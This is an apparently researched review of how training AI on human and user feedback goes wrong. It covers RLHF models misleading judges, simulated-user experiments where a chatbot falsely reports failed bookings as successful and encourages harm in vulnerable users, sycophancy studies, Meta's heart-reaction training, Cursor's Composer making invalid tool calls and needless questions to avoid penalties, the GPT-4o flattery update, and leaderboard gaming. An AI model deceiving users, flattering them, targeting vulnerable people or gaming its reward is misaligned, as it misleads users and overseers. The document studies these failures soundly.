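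Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Accuracy rose, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased far less than in the main experiments. But approval rose only slightly or fell, so someone who relied on it would have missed the improvement. In the reading task, approval lagged behind accuracy because the training did not improve the explanations, which left many judges unsure.

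### A reward model that never saw the story

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) reports serious problems in the code for the reading experiments. The code cut off each story after 482 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of the average story's length. According to a check with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story.

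The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, which left almost nothing to reward except persuasive arguments. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the language model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and prompted it to reason before answering. Training against the general reward model raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the other changes but removed the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance.

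Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They said that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the specialized reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long article. That fairly describes some human judges, but their original paper presented the training as standard practice and didn't mention the cutoff or the withheld passage.

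The critique is strong evidence against the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading in this way. But the human judges still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers, even though they had the passage. Arguments that had developed to satisfy a judge without the story also convinced people who could consult it. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so it is unknown how often people would accept the wrong answers their corrected model still gave.

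The programming result has held up better. The experiment's code also cut off about 30 percent of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept the general risk, and say that training on users' feedback has already led released products to mislead people.

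### Simulated users who reward harm

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Language models played the users and supplied the ratings. The procedure still had the form of live judging, because the researchers fitted no reward model and each round of training used new ratings of the chatbot's latest conversations.

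In one task, the chatbot tried to book something for the user, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating when told about it. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user from making the trip. As with the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object, the judge couldn't see what had actually happened. In another task, users wanted support for harmful plans such as theft or drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage those plans.

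The researchers then changed this second task so that only 2 percent of the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. After training, the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour in conversations with these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original model. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

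This kind of targeting depends on information about the judge. The model's input usually contains nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so training can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. Users reveal much more about themselves. In interactive evolution, where one person often judges every candidate, the search can adapt to that person's weaknesses without identifying them.

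Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users and chose situations in which they expected trouble. They didn't test real users because of the cost and ethical problems. Their results show what training can do when some users reward harm, but not how many real users would do so.

### Confident wording

Judges could use confidence as a shortcut, because a confident tone is easier to notice than a fact is to check. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer some requests authoritatively and others cautiously. Crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay, made about 7,200 judgements of 1,500 answers, including some written in simple or complex language. Some workers rated overall quality, and others marked particular kinds of error. The researchers checked a sample of 300 answers more carefully themselves.

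Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased, but the opposite results are hard to explain unless tone affected the crowdworkers' judgments.

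Assertiveness also correlated with rated quality (0.68), but this is weaker evidence because better answers may deserve more confidence. In a separate set of 900 answers, refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Optimizing for such ratings would reward answering every question confidently more than getting the facts right.

Hosking and colleagues looked for this effect in existing models. Llama 2, which its developers had trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's model Command at the same rated quality. But the models differed in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked for Cohere.

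### Flattery

Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery from an AI system. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) described two experiments on sycophancy with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* in 2026 added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. In two of the three experiments, people imagined having done something that members of an online forum had judged to be wrong, then read a reply that defended or criticized the action. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

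Participants rated the quality of flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher. In the live chats, they also trusted the flattering chatbot 8 to 9 percent more and were 13 percent more likely to say they would use it again. They came away 25 percent more certain that they had been in the right and 10 percent less willing to make amends. Judges tend to think an answer is good if it has persuaded them, so their ratings partly measure persuasion.

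The comparison may exaggerate the appeal of flattery, because the other chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the praise. The condemnation may also have been unfair, since nobody established who was right in the real conflicts.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, added an ordinary assistant to the comparison. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy first, one told to flatter mildly, one told to flatter strongly, and one given no special instructions. On a test in which a user kept pushing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version scored 81.9 percent, the ordinary one 59.6 percent, and the strongly flattering one 8.7 percent.

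In two studies, 200 people discussed disputed policies with one of these assistants and 198 others asked one for feedback on their emails. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary assistant. Each version had only about 50 people per study, so the studies could have missed a small preference for flattery. The policy questions had no correct answers, so the ratings don't measure how often people prefer a wrong answer to a right one.

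*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) also found that more flattery doesn't always earn more approval. Trust and perceived competence did not rise steadily as replies became more supportive, and in most conditions the most flattering replies seemed less warm. If liking peaks at moderate flattery, selecting replies by approval should stop increasing flattery at that point, though that amount may still make replies less accurate. On one test, Naveed and Fain's ordinary assistant agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the accurate version.

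*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people. Given a choice of response styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. That choice isn't a mistake for someone who wants comfort. But after three weeks, people who had used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real social interactions. A rating given at the end of a single conversation can't reflect this effect.

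### Helping people judge more accurately

The judges may have made mistakes because they were hurried or inexpert. More time seems likely to help, because the people who produced the reading task's answer key had no time limit. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or the judges' skill, so they couldn't measure the effect of either. They did screen the judges, keeping only 35 of 45 readers and 10 of 20 programmers after a trial round, and they rewarded readers for accuracy, paying $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

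Tools help if people use them thoroughly. Suppose a faulty program has a 90 percent chance of passing any one test, independently of the others. It will pass three tests 73 percent of the time but 34 tests only 3 percent of the time. But real tests aren't independent, and a program can pass all the simple ones and fail only on unusual inputs. Rewarding programs for passing the two easiest tests encourages programs like that. This may be why people who could run the programs still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

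The largest measured gain came from giving the models the evidence. In the corrected reading experiment, accuracy reached 72 percent when the reward model and the language model had the full story, but stayed close to chance when they didn't. The judge in training was a program rather than a person, and not all of the gain came from better judging, because the language model also benefited from having the story. Still, correct answers win approval more reliably when the judge can check them.

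Asking judges specific questions may also help, since overall ratings give so little weight to factual errors. But Hosking and colleagues found that general impressions affect these answers too. When they showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request, the workers reported more factual errors in it, although its facts were no less accurate. The effect of assertive wording also appeared when workers were looking specifically for errors.

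AI systems can also help the judge, for instance by criticizing an answer or debating it with each other. The results so far are mixed. Among the experiments Wen and colleagues cite, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a two-turn debate didn't help people answer hard reading questions, while Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped people supervise unreliable experts. Wen and colleagues note that most of these methods still need testing on subtle, misleading errors.

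Warnings seem less promising. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that people rated a reply lower when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much. A warning can therefore change a judge's ratings without making the judge better at recognizing a good answer.

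Williams and colleagues tried adding a second judge, a language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data. With this filter, the chatbot in the booking task stopped falsely reporting success but learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to spot. A second judge reduces reward hacking only to the extent that it detects hacking that the first judge misses.

### Who judged during training

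The experiments on reading, programming and confident wording found errors in people's own verdicts, which a perfect reward model would reproduce. But none of the experiments with real people used their verdicts on new answers to guide training.

| Study | What training optimized | Who judged the answers | Outside measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Reward models or two easy tests | 45 people with time limits | Answer key or full set of tests |
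| Williams and colleagues | Ratings from simulated users | Simulated users | Mostly checks by another language model |
| Hosking and colleagues | Nothing (instructions changed the wording) | Crowdworkers | The researchers' own labels |
| Cheng and colleagues | Nothing (instructions set the chatbot's attitude) | 2,405 participants | Forum verdicts, for the imagined situations only |
| Naveed and Fain | Nothing (instructions set the assistant's style) | 398 participants | Separate accuracy tests and AI grading of the emails |

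Training Wen and colleagues' model with live judges instead of reward models might have improved its accuracy, at least until its arguments became more persuasive. The judges had the passage, which the reward models lacked, and at first they approved of right answers slightly more often than wrong ones.

To find out, researchers would need people to judge each new answer during training without seeing the answer key. The reading task had 8,525 training questions. Judging one answer to each question, at three minutes per answer, would take about 426 hours and cost between $12,800 and $25,600 at the rates Wen and colleagues paid. A large AI company could easily afford that, but reinforcement learning usually needs many answers to each question, which would raise the cost.

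## Observations of AI products trained on their users' reactions

Paying people to judge every answer during training is expensive, but a company with a popular AI product gets judgements from its users for free. Users press thumbs-up buttons, put hearts on messages, keep or delete code the AI writes, and complain. Several companies now train on these reactions and have described the results.

Most of these users aren't trying to train anything, so a heart reaction may mean "thanks" or "goodbye" rather than "good answer". A data pipeline also has to record their reactions and convert them into numerical rewards before they can influence training. If the product gets worse, the fault may lie in the reactions themselves, in a learned predictor of them, or in the pipeline.

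### Hearts for a chatbot

Users of the chatbot Meta AI can react to a message with a heart, called a Love Reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts to train a language model at Meta. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

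The researchers fitted a reward model to a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. They then trained three versions of the language model. They optimized all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), each scored by a separate reward model. Predicted hearts had a weight of zero in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive one. The researchers then ran an A/B test, assigning users to the versions at random and comparing their behaviour. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

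| Version | Rise in predicted hearts | Rise in real hearts | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | none | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 18% | 9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 33% | 28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Real users reacted more warmly to both versions, and most warmly to the one trained hardest to earn hearts. The predicted direction of the change was therefore correct. The predicted size may have been correct too, since the margins of error run from about 1 to 19 percent for the moderate version and from 19 to 37 percent for the aggressive one. The predicted and real reactions rose together, unlike the proxy and gold scores in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

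The margins of error are calculated as if every prompt were a separate trial, but one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger and the moderate version's gain could be due to chance. The gains are also small in absolute terms, since a 28 percent rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000.

The trained versions sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Heart reactions increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. The helpfulness score fell by about 16 percent in the aggressive version. That score is itself a proxy, because it came from a reward model fitted to annotators' choices, but the drop suggests that users were rewarding something other than useful answers.

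The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Even a perfect predictor of users' reactions would have done this. Han and colleagues relied on the safety score to compensate, which it mostly did. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the rate of violations rose from 11.4 percent to just under 13 percent in both trained versions.

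### Needless goodbyes

The aggressive version began ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Han and colleagues saw this repetition only in the aggressive version, but the moderate version had a milder form of the problem. In one example, a user says hello and the chatbot replies that it was nice chatting. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

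Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart in the training data. This is a case of causal Goodhart. A pleasant conversation leads to both a friendly goodbye and a heart, but saying goodbye early doesn't make the conversation pleasant.

The goodbyes probably contributed little to the rise in real hearts. If every extra message containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to earn a heart, those messages would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. Farewells without the word would add something, but most of the increase must have come from elsewhere, most likely the warmer tone.

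That suggests two separate faults. People liked the warmer tone, so live judges would have rewarded it too, however much it reduced helpfulness. The misplaced goodbyes look more like an error in the predictor, since someone who has just said hello is unlikely to give a heart to a goodbye. This is a guess, because Han and colleagues don't report how many hearts the goodbyes received.

They also don't report whether people who used the trained versions kept coming back. The evidence linking hearts to continued use came from ordinary traffic, and the link may not hold once a model has learned other ways to earn hearts. As a remedy, they suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that also score highly on helpfulness, but they had not yet tried this.

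### Suggestions that programmers accept

Cursor, a code editor, suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer can accept a suggestion by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes how the company trained the suggestion model on these decisions. Cursor used each decision directly as a reward. It could instead have trained a second program to predict which suggestions people would accept, then hidden the unpromising ones.

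In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Its update method works properly only with reactions to the current version, so Cursor kept releasing new versions and collecting reactions to them. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours.

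The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Of these products, this is the closest to pure live judging, and Cursor reports no reward hacking in it. But acceptance is still a proxy for usefulness. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimized Copilot, a rival to Cursor, for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the average is 0.65 for a single-word suggestion that users accept 90 percent of the time, but 0.10 for a whole function that they accept 35 percent of the time, although the function might save far more work.

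The fault would lie in counting every acceptance equally. Users would make no mistake by accepting the single word, and no predictor would have misjudged them. Cursor's actual reward accounts for the size of a suggestion, and GitHub now also optimizes for the number of characters that users accept and keep.

### A coding agent retrained every five hours

Cursor went further with Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Its *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated sessions, but simulated users are much less realistic than simulated computers. Cursor therefore collected real users' responses to the current version, converted them into rewards and adjusted the model. It released the new version if a set of coding tests showed that nothing had become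 significantly worse. The cycle took about five hours.

In an A/B test, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. Cursor doesn't report the number of users, the margins of error, or whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. An edit may stay in the code because it is good or because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, so a bug that appears a week later has no effect on the reward.

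Composer also learned two ways of avoiding bad scores. The first involved tool calls, the structured requests by which an agent asks to read a file or run a command. Cursor's software discarded any example with an invalid tool call before it reached training. If success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point, and the agent has a 20 percent chance of completing a task, an honest attempt scores −0.6 points on average, while an invalid call avoids any penalty. Training therefore discouraged ordinary failures but not invalid calls, and Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

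The other habit was harder to recognise because it resembled good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written, and it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never made asking more of them score worse than doing the work. Cursor says the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if nobody had intervened. Its staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, but Cursor doesn't explain what they changed.

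Both habits depended on the models being able to do nothing without a penalty. Cursor deliberately set the suggestion model's reward for showing nothing at zero, so that it would make no suggestion when it was probably wrong. In Composer, the engineers had accidentally created similar ways to avoid a penalty.

As far as the account shows, no user approved of a broken tool call or a needless question. The mistakes came from the pipeline, so doing without a reward model doesn't guarantee that the reward matches the user's verdict. The total error still has two parts:

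want − reward = (want − verdict) + (verdict − reward)

When a person breeds pictures, there is practically no gap between their choice and what the system selects, because the picture they click on becomes a parent. In a commercial product, software decides which reactions count, how much they count and which examples to discard. An error in those decisions can do the same damage as an error in a reward model. Knox and Stone's agents went in circles for a related reason, because their trainers gave more reward than punishment and the program added it up.

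Cursor argues that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users complain when their work doesn't get done. This argument is good for faults that users notice, but much weaker for code that works in ordinary cases and fails in rare ones, like the faulty programs that Wen and colleagues' judges accepted.

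Models can also develop such habits when trained without live users. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the next model with reinforcement learning in simulated sessions. The agent sometimes put long passages of reasoning into code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor again relied on monitoring and added rewards as problems appeared.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

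On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably increased the flattery further, because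 users sometimes favour agreeable answers, as Cheng and colleagues also found in experiments.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward. During training, the model writes new answers that no user has seen, so a program must have scored them, presumably a reward model fitted to earlier ratings. That reward model may have made mistakes. But OpenAI then gave the finished update to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. They were reacting to the new answers themselves, so their approval can't be a reward model's mistaken prediction.

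Users' approval also led OpenAI to release the update, a decision it later called wrong. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for it.

The testers may have noticed more because they were comparing the model with OpenAI's written description of how it should behave, while most users had only their own conversations to go on. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may enjoy praise in one conversation but tire of it, or be harmed by it, over many.

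Users also helped to expose the problem, which became clear in wide use after a small test had failed to reveal it. OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days after the full release before it decided to act. It has since promised to test for flattery, give more weight to testers' impressions, and block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

How much the thumbs data contributed to the problem is still uncertain. OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without this new signal to measure its effect, and it has published no such comparison.

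### Choosing a model by public vote

One of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena). Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model and publishes a ranking. AI companies can also test unreleased models there under false names. A company that submits several versions and releases the one with the most votes is doing best-of-n sampling on whole models, with live human judges and no reward model.

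In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private model versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested ten. Both companies could withhold poor results. Singh and colleagues argue that picking the best of many noisy scores inflates ratings, which is an example of the optimizer's curse.

How much testing multiple versions inflates scores is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect but give inconsistent figures: a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena replied that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said this gain would disappear as new votes came in.

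A rough calculation supports Arena on the part of a rating gain that comes from luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest of 50 such ratings for equally strong versions would be about 14 points, or 2.25 standard errors, above their true value. On the usual scale, a 14-point advantage raises the expected win rate from 50 to 52 percent. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than vote noise can produce.

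Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, and a gap this small is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. That gap is harder to explain by chance, and it suggests that a company can gain more by testing different versions than identical ones.

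Arena says that any substantial gain must come from a better model. That is true if "better" means that voters prefer it. Fresh votes remove the luck from a winner's rating, but not a bias that old and new voters share. In a statement on X quoted by The Decoder, the site's operators called it "a positive thing" if testing helps models optimize for millions of people's preferences. That is fair only to the extent that people prefer good answers.

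In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a small language model on different amounts of Arena data. Without any, the model won 23.5 percent of its contests against a similar model on a set of difficult Arena prompts. When 70 percent of the training data came from Arena, it won 49.9 percent. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed only from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. As Arena objected, a language model judged these contests, so they don't measure how people would have voted. The training may also have improved skills that a multiple-choice test can't detect, so the flat MMLU score doesn't prove that the model became no more capable.

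Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site, and Arena was defending its own ranking.

### Llama 4 and the correction for style

In April 2025, an experimental chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on the site. The standard version, which Meta released to the public, later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The site's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model "to optimize for human preference".

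Meta denied that it had trained on test questions, and nobody has shown that it did. It also hasn't explained how it customized the model. The models ranked second and 32nd were different, so the gap shows how many votes customization may have added but not whether the customized version was less accurate. Maverick also did poorly on a Fiction.live test that asks questions about very long stories. That test compared Maverick with other models, not one version of Maverick with the other, so it doesn't show whether customization reduced accuracy either.

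Arena already had a way to estimate how much presentation affects votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model. For answer length, the formula is

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + c × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance that A wins divided by the chance that B wins. The constant c, which the program estimates from the votes, measures how much length helps. Because the formula divides by the total length, 20 extra words matter much more in a 40-word answer than in a 520-word one. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the strongest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Llama 4 fell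 from second place to fifth.

Arena later added emoji and emotional tone to the factors its ranking corrects for, and the experimental version of Llama 4 dropped. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64 percent of the time, and very negative answers had beaten mildly negative ones 65 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

These corrections are useful but can't replace an outside measure of quality. A step-by-step explanation is longer and often more accurate, so correcting for length may penalize real quality. Correcting for cheerfulness may do the same if the cheerful model is also a better one. Li and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose randomized trials, which could vary an answer's length or format without changing its content. The corrections also cover only the features someone has thought to count, so a developer who wants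 votes can look for others.

### What the site changed by 2026

Arena still allows companies to test many private versions. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, guards against lucky scores by treating a rating earned before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. To prevent the kind of substitution that made the Llama 4 ranking misleading, the policy also requires a model with an early public listing to be identical to the one the company releases. If the two differ, Arena removes the listed model until it can retest it, but neither rule changes what voters like.

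New ways of collecting votes have brought new biases. In 2026, Arena began interrupting some ordinary chats to ask users to choose between two answers. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena added both effects to its formula in May. The second bias is a particular problem for a product that trains on its own users, because they are already used to its style.

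In June, Arena introduced a ranking of agents based on user behaviour, such as downloading files or expressing disapproval, as well as votes. One of its measures, called steerability, checked whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Models earned no credit for getting things right the first time, and making more mistakes gave them more chances to score. Another measure rewarded quick recovery from failed commands but not avoiding failures. Arena revised both in the autumn. It doesn't report that any developer had exploited the original versions, but an agent trained on either could have raised its score by making errors it could fix.

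### How much weight the companies' accounts can bear

A company's admission that its own product misbehaved is fairly strong evidence that the behaviour occurred. Cursor had no obvious reason to invent broken tool calls, and OpenAI had reason to prefer a less embarrassing story. The A/B tests are also good evidence, at least about users' reactions, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the new version simply went to friendlier users.

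The explanations are less certain. OpenAI changed several things at once, and Cursor published neither its reward function nor the data behind its diagnosis. Outsiders can't repeat either company's training or question its users. Arena, by contrast, publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, which helped Singh and colleagues challenge it.

The accounts also can't show how often this kind of training goes wrong, because companies choose which cases to publish and can describe only the faults they found. A chatbot that says goodbye to someone who has just arrived is easy to spot in the logs. But if training had made answers slightly more persuasive and slightly less accurate, users would have approved, the A/B test would have looked good, and the company might have had no incident to report.

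| Product | Users' signal | How it entered training or selection | What improved | What went wrong | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Hearts on messages | A learned predictor, alongside helpfulness and safety scores | Hearts rose 9.7% or 28% | Lower helpfulness score, needless goodbyes | Users' reactions for the tone, probably the predictor for the goodbyes |
| Cursor's suggestions | Accepting or rejecting code | Directly, as a reward | Acceptance rate rose 28% | Nothing reported | None reported |
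| GitHub Copilot | Accepting code | As the original target for optimization | 20% more characters accepted and kept after GitHub broadened the target | Risk of many short, simple suggestions | The choice of what to count |
| Cursor's Composer | Responses to the agent's work | Converted into rewards as often as every five hours | Lasting edits rose 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell 3.13% | Broken tool calls, needless questions | Data pipeline |
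| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Thumbs up or down, A/B tests | An added reward signal, then the decision to release | Early users seemed to like it | Flattery and harmful agreement | Probably users' reactions and the weighting of signals |
| Chatbot Arena and Llama 4 | Votes between two answers | Companies chose among private versions, and Meta customized one for voters | Second place in the ranking | The ranked model was not the released one, and style won votes | Voters' reactions, some luck, and the site's rules |

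## Comparisons of live human judges with learned substitutes

Breeding a design tires people because, unlike clicking a heart, it requires them to look carefully at many screens of designs. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to reduce this fatigue with surrogates, which are learned models that replace the human judge during part of an evolutionary search. A surrogate is a reward model, so these experiments compare live judges with the kind of program that live judging was supposed to make unnecessary.

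### Learning a user's taste during the search

In *Towards Automated Artificial Evolution for Computer-generated Images*, Baluja, Pomerleau and Jochem (1994) trained five kinds of neural network to learn a user's preferences and then evolve similar pictures without the user. They reported shortcomings as well as successes.

Interactive evolution produces few examples to learn from, usually a few hundred ratings at most, so the search may end before the surrogate becomes useful. Takagi (2008), in *New Types of IEC Applications and Latest Research on Reducing User Fatigue*, also points out that people rate candidates relative to the others on the screen, so a 3 late in the search may mean a better picture than a 4 early on. He describes a correction that copies one candidate into the next generation. If its score falls from 3 to 2, the program adds a point to every new rating, on the assumption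 that the other candidates have improved. Surrogates learned better with this correction, although its errors accumulate. The score could also drop because the user was bored with a picture they had already seen.

Llorà, Sastry and colleagues (2005), in *Combating user fatigue in iGAs*, built their surrogate from an ordering of candidates instead. A University of Illinois patent on the approach, *Methods and systems for interactive computing*, describes the steps. The user repeatedly picks the better of two candidates. If A beats B and B beats C, the program infers that A beats C. It ranks each candidate by how many others it beats and how many beat it, then fits a formula that predicts a candidate's rank from its genes. The program searches for candidates with a high predicted rank and shows some of them to the user, whose next choices improve the formula.

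According to the patent, this reduced the number of human evaluations by a factor of three to seven. Only one user took part in the test, making ten runs at each of eight problem sizes to find strings with as many ones as possible. The patent compared the results with a theoretical estimate for ordinary breeding, not with the same user doing it. The formula added up a separate contribution from each gene, which is exactly how that task works, but few real designs are so simple.

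The patent also requires a surrogate to extrapolate, that is, to predict scores higher than any the user has given, because otherwise it couldn't lead the search to anything better. But extrapolation is also where a reward model is most likely to go wrong. If the formula has learned that a higher count of ones is better, it stays right however far the search goes, because that rule has no limit. If it has learned that fuller lips are better, a long enough search will lead it to recommend lips too full for anyone to like.

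The method also allows a check on the judge's consistency. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and then C to A, the choices form a loop, and the program discards the oldest choice. The number of loops shows how inconsistent the judge is and might reveal fatigue. It can't reveal bias, because a judge who always prefers the more confident of two answers never forms a loop.

*Efficient interactive weight tuning for tts synthesis* (Alías, Llorà and colleagues, 2006) applied the method to people's judgements of synthetic speech. Most later tests of surrogates used simulated users. *Accelerating Human-Computer Collaborative Search through Learning Comparative and Predictive User Models* (Hornby and Bongard, 2012) found that a surrogate made a search up to 2.7 times faster and 15 times more reliable at producing nearly optimal results. Learning which of two designs the user would prefer worked better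 than learning a score for each. But the simulated user was a formula that measured how closely four lines resembled a square. Its scores were not affected by fatigue or changes of mind, and a design could score well only by being close to a square.

### Where surrogates mislead

In *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Kamalian, Yeh, Takagi and colleagues (2006) tested a surrogate for human judgment with people designing a vibrating part for a micromachine. Users could promote a design, demote it or leave it alone. The surrogate guessed their choice using four rules, such as demoting designs whose beams met at a very sharp angle. It marked its guess beside each design, so users only had to correct the wrong guesses.

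In nine sessions with six people, the surrogate predicted users' judgments correctly 77 percent of the time on average, and users made 32 changes per session instead of 62. They still had to look at every design, so their mental effort probably fell by less. The surrogate was correct 85 percent of the time for people with experience of micromachines and 60 percent for people without it. One of the researchers had supplied the ratings used to tune the rules, so the surrogate worked best for people who judged designs as that researcher did.

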